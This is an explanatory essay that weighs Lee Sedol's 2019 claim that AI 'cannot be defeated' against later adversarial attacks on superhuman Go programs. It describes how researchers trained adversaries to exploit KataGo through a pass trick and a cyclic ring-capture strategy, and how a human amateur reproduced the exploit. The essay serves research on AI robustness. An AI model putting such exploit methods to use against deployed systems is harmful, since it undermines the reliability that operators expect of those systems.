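# Lee Sedol's claim that AI "cannot be defeated" and the later defeats of superhuman Go programs

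## What Lee Sedol said and what he meant

Lee Sedol is a South Korean Go player who won 18 international and 32 domestic titles in a 24-year professional career. Outside the Go world, he is known mainly for losing a match in March 2016 to AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. When he retired in November 2019, he gave the strength of AI as a reason, calling it "an entity that cannot be defeated". *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes programs that were trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and did so in nearly every game. Human experts learned to win the same way without a computer's help. Whether these defeats refute Lee's claim depends on what he meant by it.

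Lee submitted his retirement letter to the Korea Baduk Association, which governs professional Go (*baduk* in Korean) in South Korea, on 19 November 2019, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He explained his decision to the news agency Yonhap on Monday 25 November, according to Sophos' *Master Go player retires citing AI supremacy* (2019). Two sentences from that interview were reported around the world, and CNN (2019) printed both. Lee said that with the arrival of AI in Go, he had realised that "I'm not at the top even if I become the number one", however frantic his efforts. He added, "Even if I become the number one, there is an entity that cannot be ..."

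The headlines mostly dropped the first sentence and broadened the second. Inquirer's *Go grandmaster says computers 'cannot be defeated'* (2019) applied it to computers in general, and The Verge's *Former Go champion beaten by DeepMind retires after declaring AI invincible* (2019) applied it to AI in general. Yonhap's own headline, which Futurism gives in its link to the interview, was narrower. Yonhap wrote that Lee was quitting because he was "unable to win over AI Go players".

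Lee also had reasons other than AI for retiring. Futurism reported that he had left the Korean professional league over its handling of money, and that his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan. Gizmodo also mentioned his dispute with the association.

### The rules of Go

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, with Black first. Stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone along the grid lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that are next to each other along the lines form a chain and share their liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures the whole chain and removes it from the board.

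A chain is permanently safe once it encloses two separate empty points, which players call eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture it, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties, and most rule sets forbid such a move. Without two eyes, a surrounded group can survive only by capturing some of the stones around it first. The outcome of such a race depends on how many liberties each side has, and a player who miscounts can lose a very large group in one move.

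A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese rules, which governed Lee's match with AlphaGo, each side then counts its stones on the board plus the empty points they surround. White adds a fixed bonus, called komi, for having moved second. KubeDojo's *Chapter 48*, an online text on AlphaGo, gives the komi in that match as 7.5 points. The half point rules out ties. Professional games often end before counting because a player who sees no way to win resigns.

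When one player is clearly weaker, they take Black and start with two or more stones already on the board, called handicap stones. A game on even terms has none.

### How the programs choose a move

Go has far too many possible continuations for any computer to check them all. AlphaGo therefore combined neural networks with a method of looking ahead called Monte Carlo tree search, as Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* outlines. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose numbers are adjusted during training until its outputs are useful. One of AlphaGo's networks gave each legal move a probability, in effect producing a list of suggestions, and another estimated the chance of winning from a given position.

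The search uses these outputs to decide where to look. Each step of looking ahead, or visit, starts from the position on the board and follows a line of play through the continuations explored so far. In the form that AlphaGo made standard, the program picks at every position the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average winning estimate from earlier visits to the move, and P is the probability that the network gave the move. N is the number of visits to the position so far, n is the number of visits to this particular move, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. When the line reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the result to update the Q of every move along the line. The program then starts again from the current board position. Once it has used up its visits, it plays the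 move it visited most. It generally plays better when it is allowed more visits.

The second term of the formula is large for moves that the network rates as likely and the search hasn't tried much. By design, the program therefore searches very little of the board. At equal visits, a move with P = 0.3 gets an exploration bonus 3,000 times as large as that of a move with P = 0.0001. The unlikely move may get hardly any visits, and it usually isn't worth visiting.

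AlphaGo learned first from the games of strong human players and then from self-play, meaning games against itself. DeepMind's later AlphaGo Zero used self-play alone. KataGo, which the programmer David Wu created and released in 2019, trains the same way. The program plays itself, using the search to find better moves than the network would suggest alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the search's choices and the winner, and the improved network plays the next batch of games. The network learns only from positions that its own style of play leads to or comes close to.

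### The match of 2016

AlphaGo had already beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 when it met Lee. But Fan was a 2-dan professional and Lee a 9-dan, the highest rank, and Lee took the challenge lightly. He recalled in Lee Han-soo and Park Si-soo's *'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* (2017) that he had said he would win every game or lose just one. In *8 years later*, an article for Google's blog, Lee (2024) wrote that he had expected "an easy victory" and had underestimated how powerful AI could be.

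Lee lost the first three games. In the second, AlphaGo's move 37 startled the commentators; Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Both sides used up their full two hours in that game, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

Lee won the fourth game, on 13 March. He played White, and AlphaGo stood well for the first half. It then answered Lee's move 78 with a mistake, never recovered, and resigned after 180 moves, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes figures that Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, gave the same day. AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at around 70% when it made the mistake at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87, although its position had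 been getting worse since the mistake.

Google put the chance of move 78 at 1 in 10,000 as well. If AlphaGo's search gave the move a similar probability, it had probably explored the move very little before Lee played it. This is an inference from how the search works, but it fits the late drop in the estimate.

The American professional Michael Redmond, commentating, called move 78 "really brilliant" and said that it enabled Lee to win. But Asia Economy's *Human Imagination* notes a lasting disagreement over whether it was even the best move available. In 2019, Lee told Yonhap that he probably owed the win to a bug, because AlphaGo had responded oddly to a tricky move. Courthouse News quotes him as saying, "My white 78 was not a move that should be countered straightforwardly."

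AlphaGo won the fifth game and the match, 4–1. Lee was disappointed but didn't yet call AlphaGo invincible. On the day of the last game, Janjevic (2016) reported in *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee* that Lee said AlphaGo was "still at a level that can be challenged by humans".

The programs got much stronger between that sentence and the one from 2019. DeepMind's Aja Huang said in June 2016 that the team had patched the weakness from game four, according to Wikipedia's article on AlphaGo. The next year an improved version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. After three days of self-play, a later program, AlphaGo Zero, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had lost one of its five games to Lee. DeepMind was also no longer the only developer whose program could beat top professionals. In January 2019 HanDol, a program from the South Korean company NHN, beat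 five of the country's best players, according to a Yonhap report in The Korea Times (2021).

### Two readings of "cannot be defeated"

Lee's phrase can mean that no human will win on even terms by playing better Go (the sporting reading). It can also mean that no opponent, human or machine, can reliably beat the program, whether by playing well or by playing strangely (the worst-case reading).

The worst-case reading is a very strong claim. Go has no luck and no hidden information, the half point in the komi rules out ties, and under rules that forbid repeating a whole-board position every game must end. Working backwards from the finished games shows that one of the two colours has a strategy that wins against any play, though nobody knows which colour on the full board with 7.5 points of komi. So even a perfect player would lose half its games to another perfect player if they alternated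 colours, and "unbeatable" has to mean something like "never worse than even over many games".

Write W(s, p) for the share of games that an opponent s wins against a program p, with colours alternating. Two perfect players give 1/2. The exploitability of p is then

max over all s of W(s, p) − 1/2

which is what the best possible opponent gains beyond what perfect play would allow. On the worst-case reading Lee was saying that this number is close to zero. On the sporting reading he was saying that W(h, p) is tiny for every human h who sits down to play good Go. These come apart easily. Suppose a program has a single blind spot, and one odd strategy can reach it in every game. Its exploitability is then 1/2, the highest possible, while every player who doesn't know the strategy goes on losing exactly as before.

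People who write about the later defeats tend to conflate the two readings. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) quotes Lee's phrase and contrasts it with a win over KataGo by Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur. That win refutes the worst-case reading. It is less clear that it refutes the sporting one, because "superhuman" ordinarily means stronger than the best humans in ordinary games, and a program can be that and still have an exploitable weakness.

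The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes further and argues that the programs are not even superhuman, because strong human players beat the strongest of them. The post has a point. Pelrine is a human and he won, so the sporting reading can be defended only because of its last words, "by playing better Go", and the rules of Go award the win to whoever has more points, regardless of style. A defender of Lee needs some way to tell better Go from a trick, or no evidence could count against the claim.

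I think we can tell an exploit from better play by whether the method also works against other opponents. A player who has become better at Go does better against strong opponents in general. A method that beats certain programs but would lose badly to a competent human is an exploit. Wang and colleagues put their own programs in this category when they write that these "do not win by playing Go well".

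Lee almost certainly meant the sporting claim. The best evidence is that, in the same interview in which he called AI undefeatable, he explained how he had once defeated it and attributed the win to a bug in the program rather than to his own strength. He knew that a top program could break down when it met a move it handled badly. If he had meant the worst-case claim, he would have been contradicting himself in the same conversation. His two statements are consistent if he was talking about who is the stronger player, because winning through a bug doesn't make someone the stronger player.

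The sentence before the famous one supports the same reading. "Number one" is a rank among players, and Lee complained that reaching it no longer made anyone the best. He also described the gap between himself and AI in a player's terms, telling Yonhap that he expected to lose the first game of his upcoming match with HanDol even with a two-stone handicap.

Lee has since explained this in *나도 AI로 직업을 잃은 사람* (Yeon, 2026), an interview for the Korean paper Financial News. He had wanted to advance the technique of Go, show a way forward, and inspire people by doing so. He asked what advance or direction he could offer once players had to understand AI and follow it. Being a professional had lost its meaning for him. His complaint was that he no longer led. It would have been just as sound if someone had shown him in 2019 that a bizarre sequence of moves could crash the best program, because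 knowing how to win that way would not have made him a leader in Go again.

Lee's words can also be read as the worst-case claim, because they are absolute. He might have believed, given Huang's patch and the 100–0 score, that the weakness from game four was fixed and that the newer programs had no others. If so, he might have accepted the worst-case claim about the programs of 2019 had someone asked him. But that wouldn't mean he was making that claim, and nothing else he told Yonhap depends on it.

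### What Lee has said since

Lee's later remarks are mostly about how AI affected Go and its players. In March 2024 he told Google Korea that playing AlphaGo had been like hitting a tennis ball against a wall. He said the program had no rhythm to respond to and played so well that he felt alienated (Asia Economy, *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*). He added that learning Go from AI feels like looking at the answer sheet.

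In July of that year he told the New York Times that people used to be in awe of creativity, originality and innovation, but that much of that has vanished since AI came. Asia Economy's *Lee Sedol*, which reports the interview, adds that he had retired because he could no longer enjoy playing. His talk that September at UNIST, a science university in the Korean city of Ulsan, partly explains why. According to UNIST's *Lee Se-dol’s AlphaGo Match Reminiscences*, he had learned Go as an art and thought of a game as a work that two people make together. He told Yeon in 2026 that an art should have no correct answers. On that view, a program that supplies correct answers spoils Go even if the program can be beaten.

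At UNIST, Lee warned against too much fear and regulation of AI. In his article for Google, he called himself quite optimistic about the technology, provided that people set clear principles for it.

Lee gave another round of talks for the tenth anniversary of the match. According to the summary in Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), he said in a July 2026 lecture that AI shows overwhelming ability in limited domains, while setting the direction is up to humans. He also said that AI had widened the gap between players. Anyone can now study with a program stronger than any teacher, but the top players turned out to be better at using it.

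*알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (Jang, 2026) reports a conversation in September in which Lee returned to this. He said that if AI offers ten moves, a player who understands about three of them can rank among the best. He also said that the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, whom many regard as the strongest player alive, was that of heaven and earth, and that he would now need handicap stones to play Shin. Shin himself took two stones for his match against KataGo that July, according to *'세계 최강' 신진서, 두 점 깔고도 넘지 못한 벽* (Lee Sang-mok, 2026). This is the sporting reading in its plainest form, in which players are ranked by strength and the program is at the top. But Lee also saw some of what he had missed returning. He said that after years of study, players understand the programs well enough to have begun playing a human kind of Go again.

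Lee appears to have made no public comment, in Korean or English, on the adversarial wins. When news of Pelrine's games reached South Korea, Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI* mentioned Lee only as the last human to have beaten such a program. The closest he has come to the subject is expressing regret about 2016, when he told Yeon that he had known too little about AI and prepared poorly, and that much might have gone differently with more preparation.

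## Programs trained to beat KataGo

On the worst-case reading, Lee's claim is that the exploitability of a top Go program is close to zero. Nobody can compute that number for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. But if an opponent plays both colours equally often and wins a share w of its games against the program, the program's exploitability is at least w − 1/2. Researchers can therefore look for a weakness by training one program, called the adversary, solely to beat another, called the victim.

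A single defeat does not prove that a program plays imperfectly, because even a perfect player can lose with the worse colour. Timbers, Bard and colleagues write in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) that a perfect player never does worse on average than the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play correctly. An adversary that wins well over half its games across both colours must therefore be winning some that a perfect player in its opponent's place would have won.

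### Why researchers trusted self-play

Self-play should keep exploitability low. A program in training always faces an opponent of its own strength, and it loses games to any weakness it can find in its own play until training removes that weakness. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by switching to another. One such version is fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the average of the other's past play. In a two-player game where one side's win is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

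KataGo's training falls short of this. It gradually adjusts a network towards better moves without computing a best possible reply, and the network plays roughly its current self rather than an average of its past versions. Learning can then cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always adapts to the latest opponent moves from rock to paper to scissors and back. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that such cycles matter less among strong players, because in games like Go, players fall more nearly into a single order of strength as their skill increases.

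Training also covers very little of the game. KataGo's creator, David Wu, made this point in a Reddit thread that the user xutw21 started about the attack. He wrote that self-play gives superhuman performance only in positions that resemble the ones it explored. His example was Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a notoriously complicated opening. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other strong open-source programs, misjudged many of its lines, and a human who had studied those lines could exploit the mistakes.

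Some game theorists were unimpressed by the project. One critic, quoted in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, said it was textbook material that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The researchers answered that most of the machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand thought the attack would fail. The critic was right about the theory, but the theory can't be used to determine whether KataGo has a weakness, how serious it is or how hard it is to find.

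### How the adversary learns

The main victim was the strongest KataGo network at the time. Wang and colleagues kept its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fixed and hidden from the adversary. In a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During both training and play, it could also give the victim's network any position and read the network's move probabilities and estimated chance of winning. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has at least this much access.

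Freezing the victim makes the problem much easier. Timbers and colleagues explain that the victim then becomes part of the environment, so the adversary's task is a single-player one. The best strategy for that task is, by definition, the best reply to the victim.

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by adapting KataGo's own training method. The adversary played against KataGo instead of against itself, and its network learned only from its own turns. If it had also learned from KataGo's turns, it would have picked up KataGo's style.

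The researchers also changed the search. In ordinary self-play, a program uses its own network to predict both sides' moves. The adversary's search chose its own moves with the usual formula, but at the victim's turns it sampled a move from the probabilities given by the victim's network. This let it find moves that KataGo would fail to punish, even if a competent player would punish them. The method assumes the victim plays without search, so it underestimates a victim that does search. A more accurate variant runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns, which multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits.

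The adversary's network was small, needing about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's, and it started with random weights. A random player loses practically every game to KataGo and so learns little. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum, in which the adversary first played an early, much weaker version of KataGo and moved on to a later version once it was winning more than half its games. They could do this because KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training.

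Wang and colleagues tested whether the adversary was exploiting KataGo or playing better Go by tracking the computation they used and checking whether the adversary lost to players KataGo would beat.

### The pass attack

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. In this mode KataGo chooses moves using only its neural network, and Wang and colleagues put its strength at about that of a top-100 European player or a weak professional. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100, a graphics chip for data centres. That is about 0.13% of the computing time used to train KataGo, which was at least 15,881 V100 days.

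*Adversarial policies in Go*, a page by FAR AI, the research organisation that employed several of the team, describes how the adversary takes a small corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go, under which the computer scores the board as it stands. An empty region counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. Because of the stray stones, most of KataGo's territory did not count, while the adversary's corner counted in full. KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. After its final move, it predicted on average that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86.

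Many Go players didn't consider this a win. When people play, they agree after both pass on which stones are dead (unable to escape capture if play continued) and remove them before counting. By that convention, KataGo had won these games by a huge margin. Commenters on LessWrong and Reddit argued that the adversary had merely exploited a technicality, and one who claimed a rank of 6-dan called the research completely worthless.

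Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had lost under rules it was trained on. Its network receives the rule set as input, and variants of Tromp-Taylor made up the largest share of its training data. The researchers had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. KataGo's training rules do remove some dead stones automatically, but only from territory that the owner would keep even if they passed every turn, and KataGo's territory in these games didn't qualify.

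This persuaded some of the critics. One Go player on LessWrong looked up the definition and withdrew the objection. Kellin Pelrine, who later beat KataGo by hand, was also sceptical at first, and suggested on Reddit that the attack targeted the documentation of the rules more than the program. After a long exchange with Adam Gleave, he accepted that there was more to the attack than that, and he went on to join the team.

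The reply does show that KataGo made a mistake, because its input specified the rules and its pass lost the game under them. But a small amount of search prevents the mistake, since KataGo then checks what happens if its opponent also passes. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of games with its standard search and 88% with its more accurate one. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% with the more accurate search, and from 32 visits on the attack failed.

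These figures are much lower than those first announced. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the first version of the work, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported winning over half their games against KataGo using enough search to be nearly superhuman. According to the LessWrong discussion, Wu tried to reproduce this and found that KataGo stopped making the losing passes with even a tiny amount of search. The team later repeated its tests with settings closer to those of real matches and got the lower figures. The pass attack therefore works against the network without search, but few people use KataGo that way.

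Wang and colleagues then added a handwritten rule that forbade KataGo to pass until its only legal moves were inside its own permanently safe territory. The patched program won all 1,000 test games against the pass adversary. It was also nearly as strong as the unpatched program, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 at 2,048 visits.

### The cyclic attack

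Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program. They started the curriculum from an even earlier network and, once the adversary could beat the latest one, raised the victim's search in steps up to 131,072 visits per move. The resulting adversary wins by capturing a very large group of stones and doesn't depend on any scoring rule.

The team's Go expert analysed a typical game, in which the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group, which any experienced player would have called dead, in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded this group with stones that eventually connected into a ring. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to KataGo.

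From move 74, the adversary gradually placed stones around the outside of the ring. The ring then had enemy stones on both sides and lacked two eyes. KataGo could have saved it with a simple move at any time before move 189, and the analysis suggests that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. Instead, KataGo played elsewhere, and at move 189 the adversary killed the ring with the help of the "dead" stones in the middle.

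In such games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game. It often drops sharply only one move before the capture, which is then too late to prevent.

| Adversary | Victim | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Original KataGo | No search | 99.9% of 1,048 games |
| Pass | Patched KataGo | No search | 0% of 1,000 games |
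| Cyclic | Patched KataGo | No search | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Cyclic | Original KataGo | No search | 100% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic | Patched KataGo | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Cyclic | Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Cyclic | Original KataGo | 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| Cyclic | Original KataGo | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |

The results against the original program matter because the patch created a new weakness. Some Go positions contain a standoff, called a seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones, so neither player should. A program that isn't allowed to pass can run out of other moves and have to play there. In a separate run, an adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned to set up this situation, and it lost to the unpatched program. The cyclic adversary did slightly better against the original than against the patched version,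 so the patch can't explain its wins.

If the colours were evenly split, a 97.3% win rate means that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at somewhat more than 128 visits. The worst-case reading of Lee's claim is therefore false for this program by nearly the largest possible margin. The win rate at 10 million visits is less precise because it comes from only 50 games. The true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is more than a perfect player would lose. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

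More search helps the victim. The team's expert picked ten positions from games KataGo lost, each its last chance to win. At the original 1,600 visits KataGo chose a losing move in all ten, and at 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight. But search can correct the network only if it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture, because until then it relies on the same network's estimates. Adversaries trained against deeper search set up captures that took more moves to complete. In sampled games against victims with less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 8.4 in games against KataGo at 10 million visits. The team also gave KataGo 1 billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

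The cyclic adversary took far more compute to train than the pass adversary. It used about 2,223 V100 GPU days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute, although it played only about a million games to KataGo's 57 million. Most of that compute went to the victim's search in the later stages. A version from about halfway through training, which had used 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

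### Beating KataGo and losing to beginners

Tony Wang, who describes himself as a Go novice, played both adversaries. He beat the cyclic one by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and FAR AI's *Human games* lists his winning margins against the pass adversary as more than 250 points. The team also put the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

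Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. Game theorists call this kind of cycle non-transitivity. It shows that Wang and colleagues had not simply found a way to train a strong Go program with less computing power. No single scale of strength can describe all four players, because the adversary would have to rank both far below KataGo and far above it.

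Two links in the circle need qualification. When the adversary played humans, its search treated them as if they were KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo. Also, this KataGo network never played a match against top professionals. Its rating comes from a chain of games between programs, anchored to ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals. This relies on the reasonable assumption that strength is transitive among strong players who aren't exploiting each other.

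### Do other programs have the same weakness?

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against two programs it had not trained against. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, both at settings that should make them superhuman. The adversary was handicapped because its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's. These rates are low, but a beginner would normally expect to win none of those games. The wins suggest that the programs share the weakness, but they don't show how serious it is in each. Pelrine's later wins by hand, including one over Leela Zero, are better evidence on that point.

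Attacks transferred unevenly between versions of KataGo too. The cyclic adversary did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training but poorly against a very early and much weaker one. The team's expert thinks the early network was no better at judging the danger. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

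Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind, working in parallel, found something similar with AlphaZero, the company's successor to AlphaGo Zero. They used nearly the same method, with a search that drew on the victim's network and a curriculum of increasing visits. Wang and colleagues read from the published curves that the adversary won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% at 800 visits. Without the curriculum, it won only about 20% at 800 visits, so a failed attack may reflect the attacker's training more than the victim's robustness.

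The strength of that AlphaZero is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly superhuman. One estimate uses the 2016 match and puts the program slightly above Lee Sedol, but it relies on extrapolating AlphaGo's strength to one second of thinking time.

Timbers and colleagues also tested a second program, which had learned to estimate its chances of winning in a different way. It won about 77% of its games against the first program but was easier to exploit. An adversary trained against it, again without a curriculum, won roughly 40% of the time, twice the rate against the first program.

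### A victim that cannot learn

KataGo did not learn from its losses in any of these experiments, so it could lose to the same trick repeatedly. A professional who had lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for the trick in later games. Gleave conceded in the Reddit thread that this was a fair criticism of the experiments, since in practice many systems might learn from being exploited.

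The experiments therefore can't show that KataGo is more exploitable than a human champion. Nobody can test Lee Sedol the same way, by playing a million games that he doesn't remember, looking up his likely reply to any position and keeping whatever works. A person tested that way might also turn out to have blind spots. But Wang and colleagues tested KataGo as people actually use it, because a downloaded network doesn't learn from the games it plays.

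## Games played by humans, with and without the exploit

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team that trained the adversaries, ranks one level below the top amateur grade. He studied the cyclic adversary's game records and learned its strategy, which is to lure a program into forming a ring of stones, surround the ring and capture it. He then played several programs without help from a computer.

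Most of these games were against JBXKata005, a bot that someone outside the team had built on KataGo. It was the strongest bot available on the KGS server at the time, and Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. Many news reports named his opponent simply as KataGo, which is nearly right, but the score applies only to one set-up, because a bot's operator chooses its network and how long it searches. Pelrine also beat KataGo itself and Leela Zero, each using 100,000 visits per move. For KataGo, that is several hundred times the search the team estimates it needs to be superhuman.

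Unlike the trained adversary, Pelrine couldn't look up his opponent's move probabilities during a game, and he hadn't played it a million times. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could learn the method on an open program and then use it on a closed one. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat the open programs ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and Sai. They have also beaten FineArt, which belongs to the Chinese company Tencent and whose network is not public. The trained adversary had rarely beaten ELF OpenGo or Leela Zero, evidently more because of its own limitations than because the two programs could resist the attack.

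### Giving the bot nine stones

Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and nine handicap stones, and he won every time. By a common rule of thumb, each stone after the first is worth about 13 points, so a nine-stone head start is worth over 100. Wang and colleagues estimate that a professional who received nine stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

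A player can realistically overcome such a lead only by capturing a very large group. Capturing a ring of 40 stones changes the score by about 80 points, because one side loses the stones and the other gains the intersections where they stood. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

In the nine-stone game Pelrine played White. By move 38 he had set up the small group that would sit inside the ring. In an even game he would have had to lure the bot into surrounding this group. Here the handicap stones surrounded it from the start, which made the group slightly harder to set up.

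By move 141 White's stones also encircled the ring from the outside, but the encirclement had many gaps. The bot could easily have formed two eyes to make its group safe, or captured some of the white stones that held the encirclement together, but it did neither. At move 227 Pelrine captured the group and the bot resigned.

The even games followed the same course. At move 95 against Leela Zero, Pelrine passed up a safe connection and tried to surround the ring instead. At move 156 Leela Zero could still have saved its stones by capturing one of the groups around them, but it lost them and resigned at move 199. In one of the games against JBXKata005, the ring still had several liberties at move 189, but the bot could no longer save it. The bot played on past the capture, until move 237.

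Pelrine's method works on several programs, but it is still an exploit rather than better Go. A competent human would have defended at move 141, which would have left White hopelessly behind.

### Lee's games against HanDol

In December 2019, weeks after he called AI undefeatable, Lee played three games against another program, South Korea's HanDol, which had beaten five leading professionals that January. Lee would receive a two-stone handicap in the first game, play the second on even terms if he won, and go back to two stones in the third if he then lost.

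Lee had predicted he would lose the first game, but he won it on 18 December, when HanDol resigned after 92 moves. HanDol had been attacking Lee's stones and overlooked his move 78, which trapped three of its own important stones. Lee said afterwards that any professional would have found the move. They played on even terms the next day, and Lee resigned after 122 moves. On 21 December he again had a two-stone handicap and lost after 181 moves.

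HanDol made a serious mistake in reply to Lee's move 78, as AlphaGo had in 2016. Unlike Pelrine, Lee had no method for producing the mistake again. He lost the third game against HanDol with the same handicap.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo was the last of the five professionals to lose to HanDol in January 2019. He was 18, and he told Aju News that his generation would find it "a little difficult" to win even if they worked hard. In July 2026, Shin, by then the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, taking two handicap stones in each.

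The time limits also favoured Shin. According to the Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, and 30 seconds per move after that. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, so it could use at most 50 minutes in a 300-move game. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), an online course on the match, explains that the stones and the extra time were meant to give the two sides roughly equal chances. It adds that humans can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms.

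Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves. KataGo had surprised him with an early move (Cheon, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after this defeat he thought even one win would be hard.

For the second game, on 19 July, Shin prepared an opening around Mi Yuting's flying dagger, which David Wu had given as an example of an opening that programs misjudge. According to the Yangcheng Evening News, Shin chose it because the sequence fills a large part of the board, and he wanted to leave KataGo as little room as possible to make up its deficit. In the middle of the game he came under such pressure that he thought he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours.

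The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes the third game, on 21 July, as a contest over territory without fierce fighting. Shin won by 11.5 points and took the match 2–1.

Pelrine beat KataGo without a handicap more than three years before Shin beat it with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) nevertheless calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Cheon's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026) calls him the first professional to beat it in an official game, and notes the handicap.

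The exploit doesn't seem to have played any part in Shin's wins. None of these accounts describes the capture of a ring, and the margins of 4.5 and 11.5 points make one unlikely, since a captured ring would normally be worth far more. DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* (2026), a machine-written news item, mentions a successful attack on a large white group in the second game, but such attacks are a normal part of Go.

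Shin tried to keep the game simple and protect the lead, as weaker players with a head start usually do. This approach would make sense against any stronger opponent, so it counts as good Go by the same test that marks Pelrine's method as an exploit.

The margins also suggest that KataGo was the stronger player even in the games it lost. The Yangcheng Evening News values the two stones at about 17 points, and the Hong Kong Economic Journal puts Shin's lead at the start of the third game at 18.5. By these figures, KataGo gained roughly 13 points on him in the second game and 6 or 7 in the third. This shows that Shin needed much of his head start, but not how much he would have lost by without it, because he may have given up some points for safety.

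The Hong Kong Economic Journal also gives Shin's estimated chance of winning at the start of the third game as 99%, though he had lost the first game with the same lead. Such estimates come from programs that learned by playing opponents as strong as themselves, so they show how safe the lead would be if Black played like KataGo.

KataGo would have been stronger in the match with better hardware or more time. According to DoNews, it ran on four RTX 3090s, consumer graphics cards from 2020, which are enough for far more than the few hundred visits it needs to be superhuman. The stronger side in a handicap game also needs its opponent to make mistakes, and KataGo has had little training in setting traps for weaker players because it learns mainly from games against itself.

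The coverage calls the program the most advanced version available but doesn't name the network. KataGo's developers have included cyclic positions in its training since December 2022, so Shin might not have been able to copy Pelrine's method even if he had wanted to.

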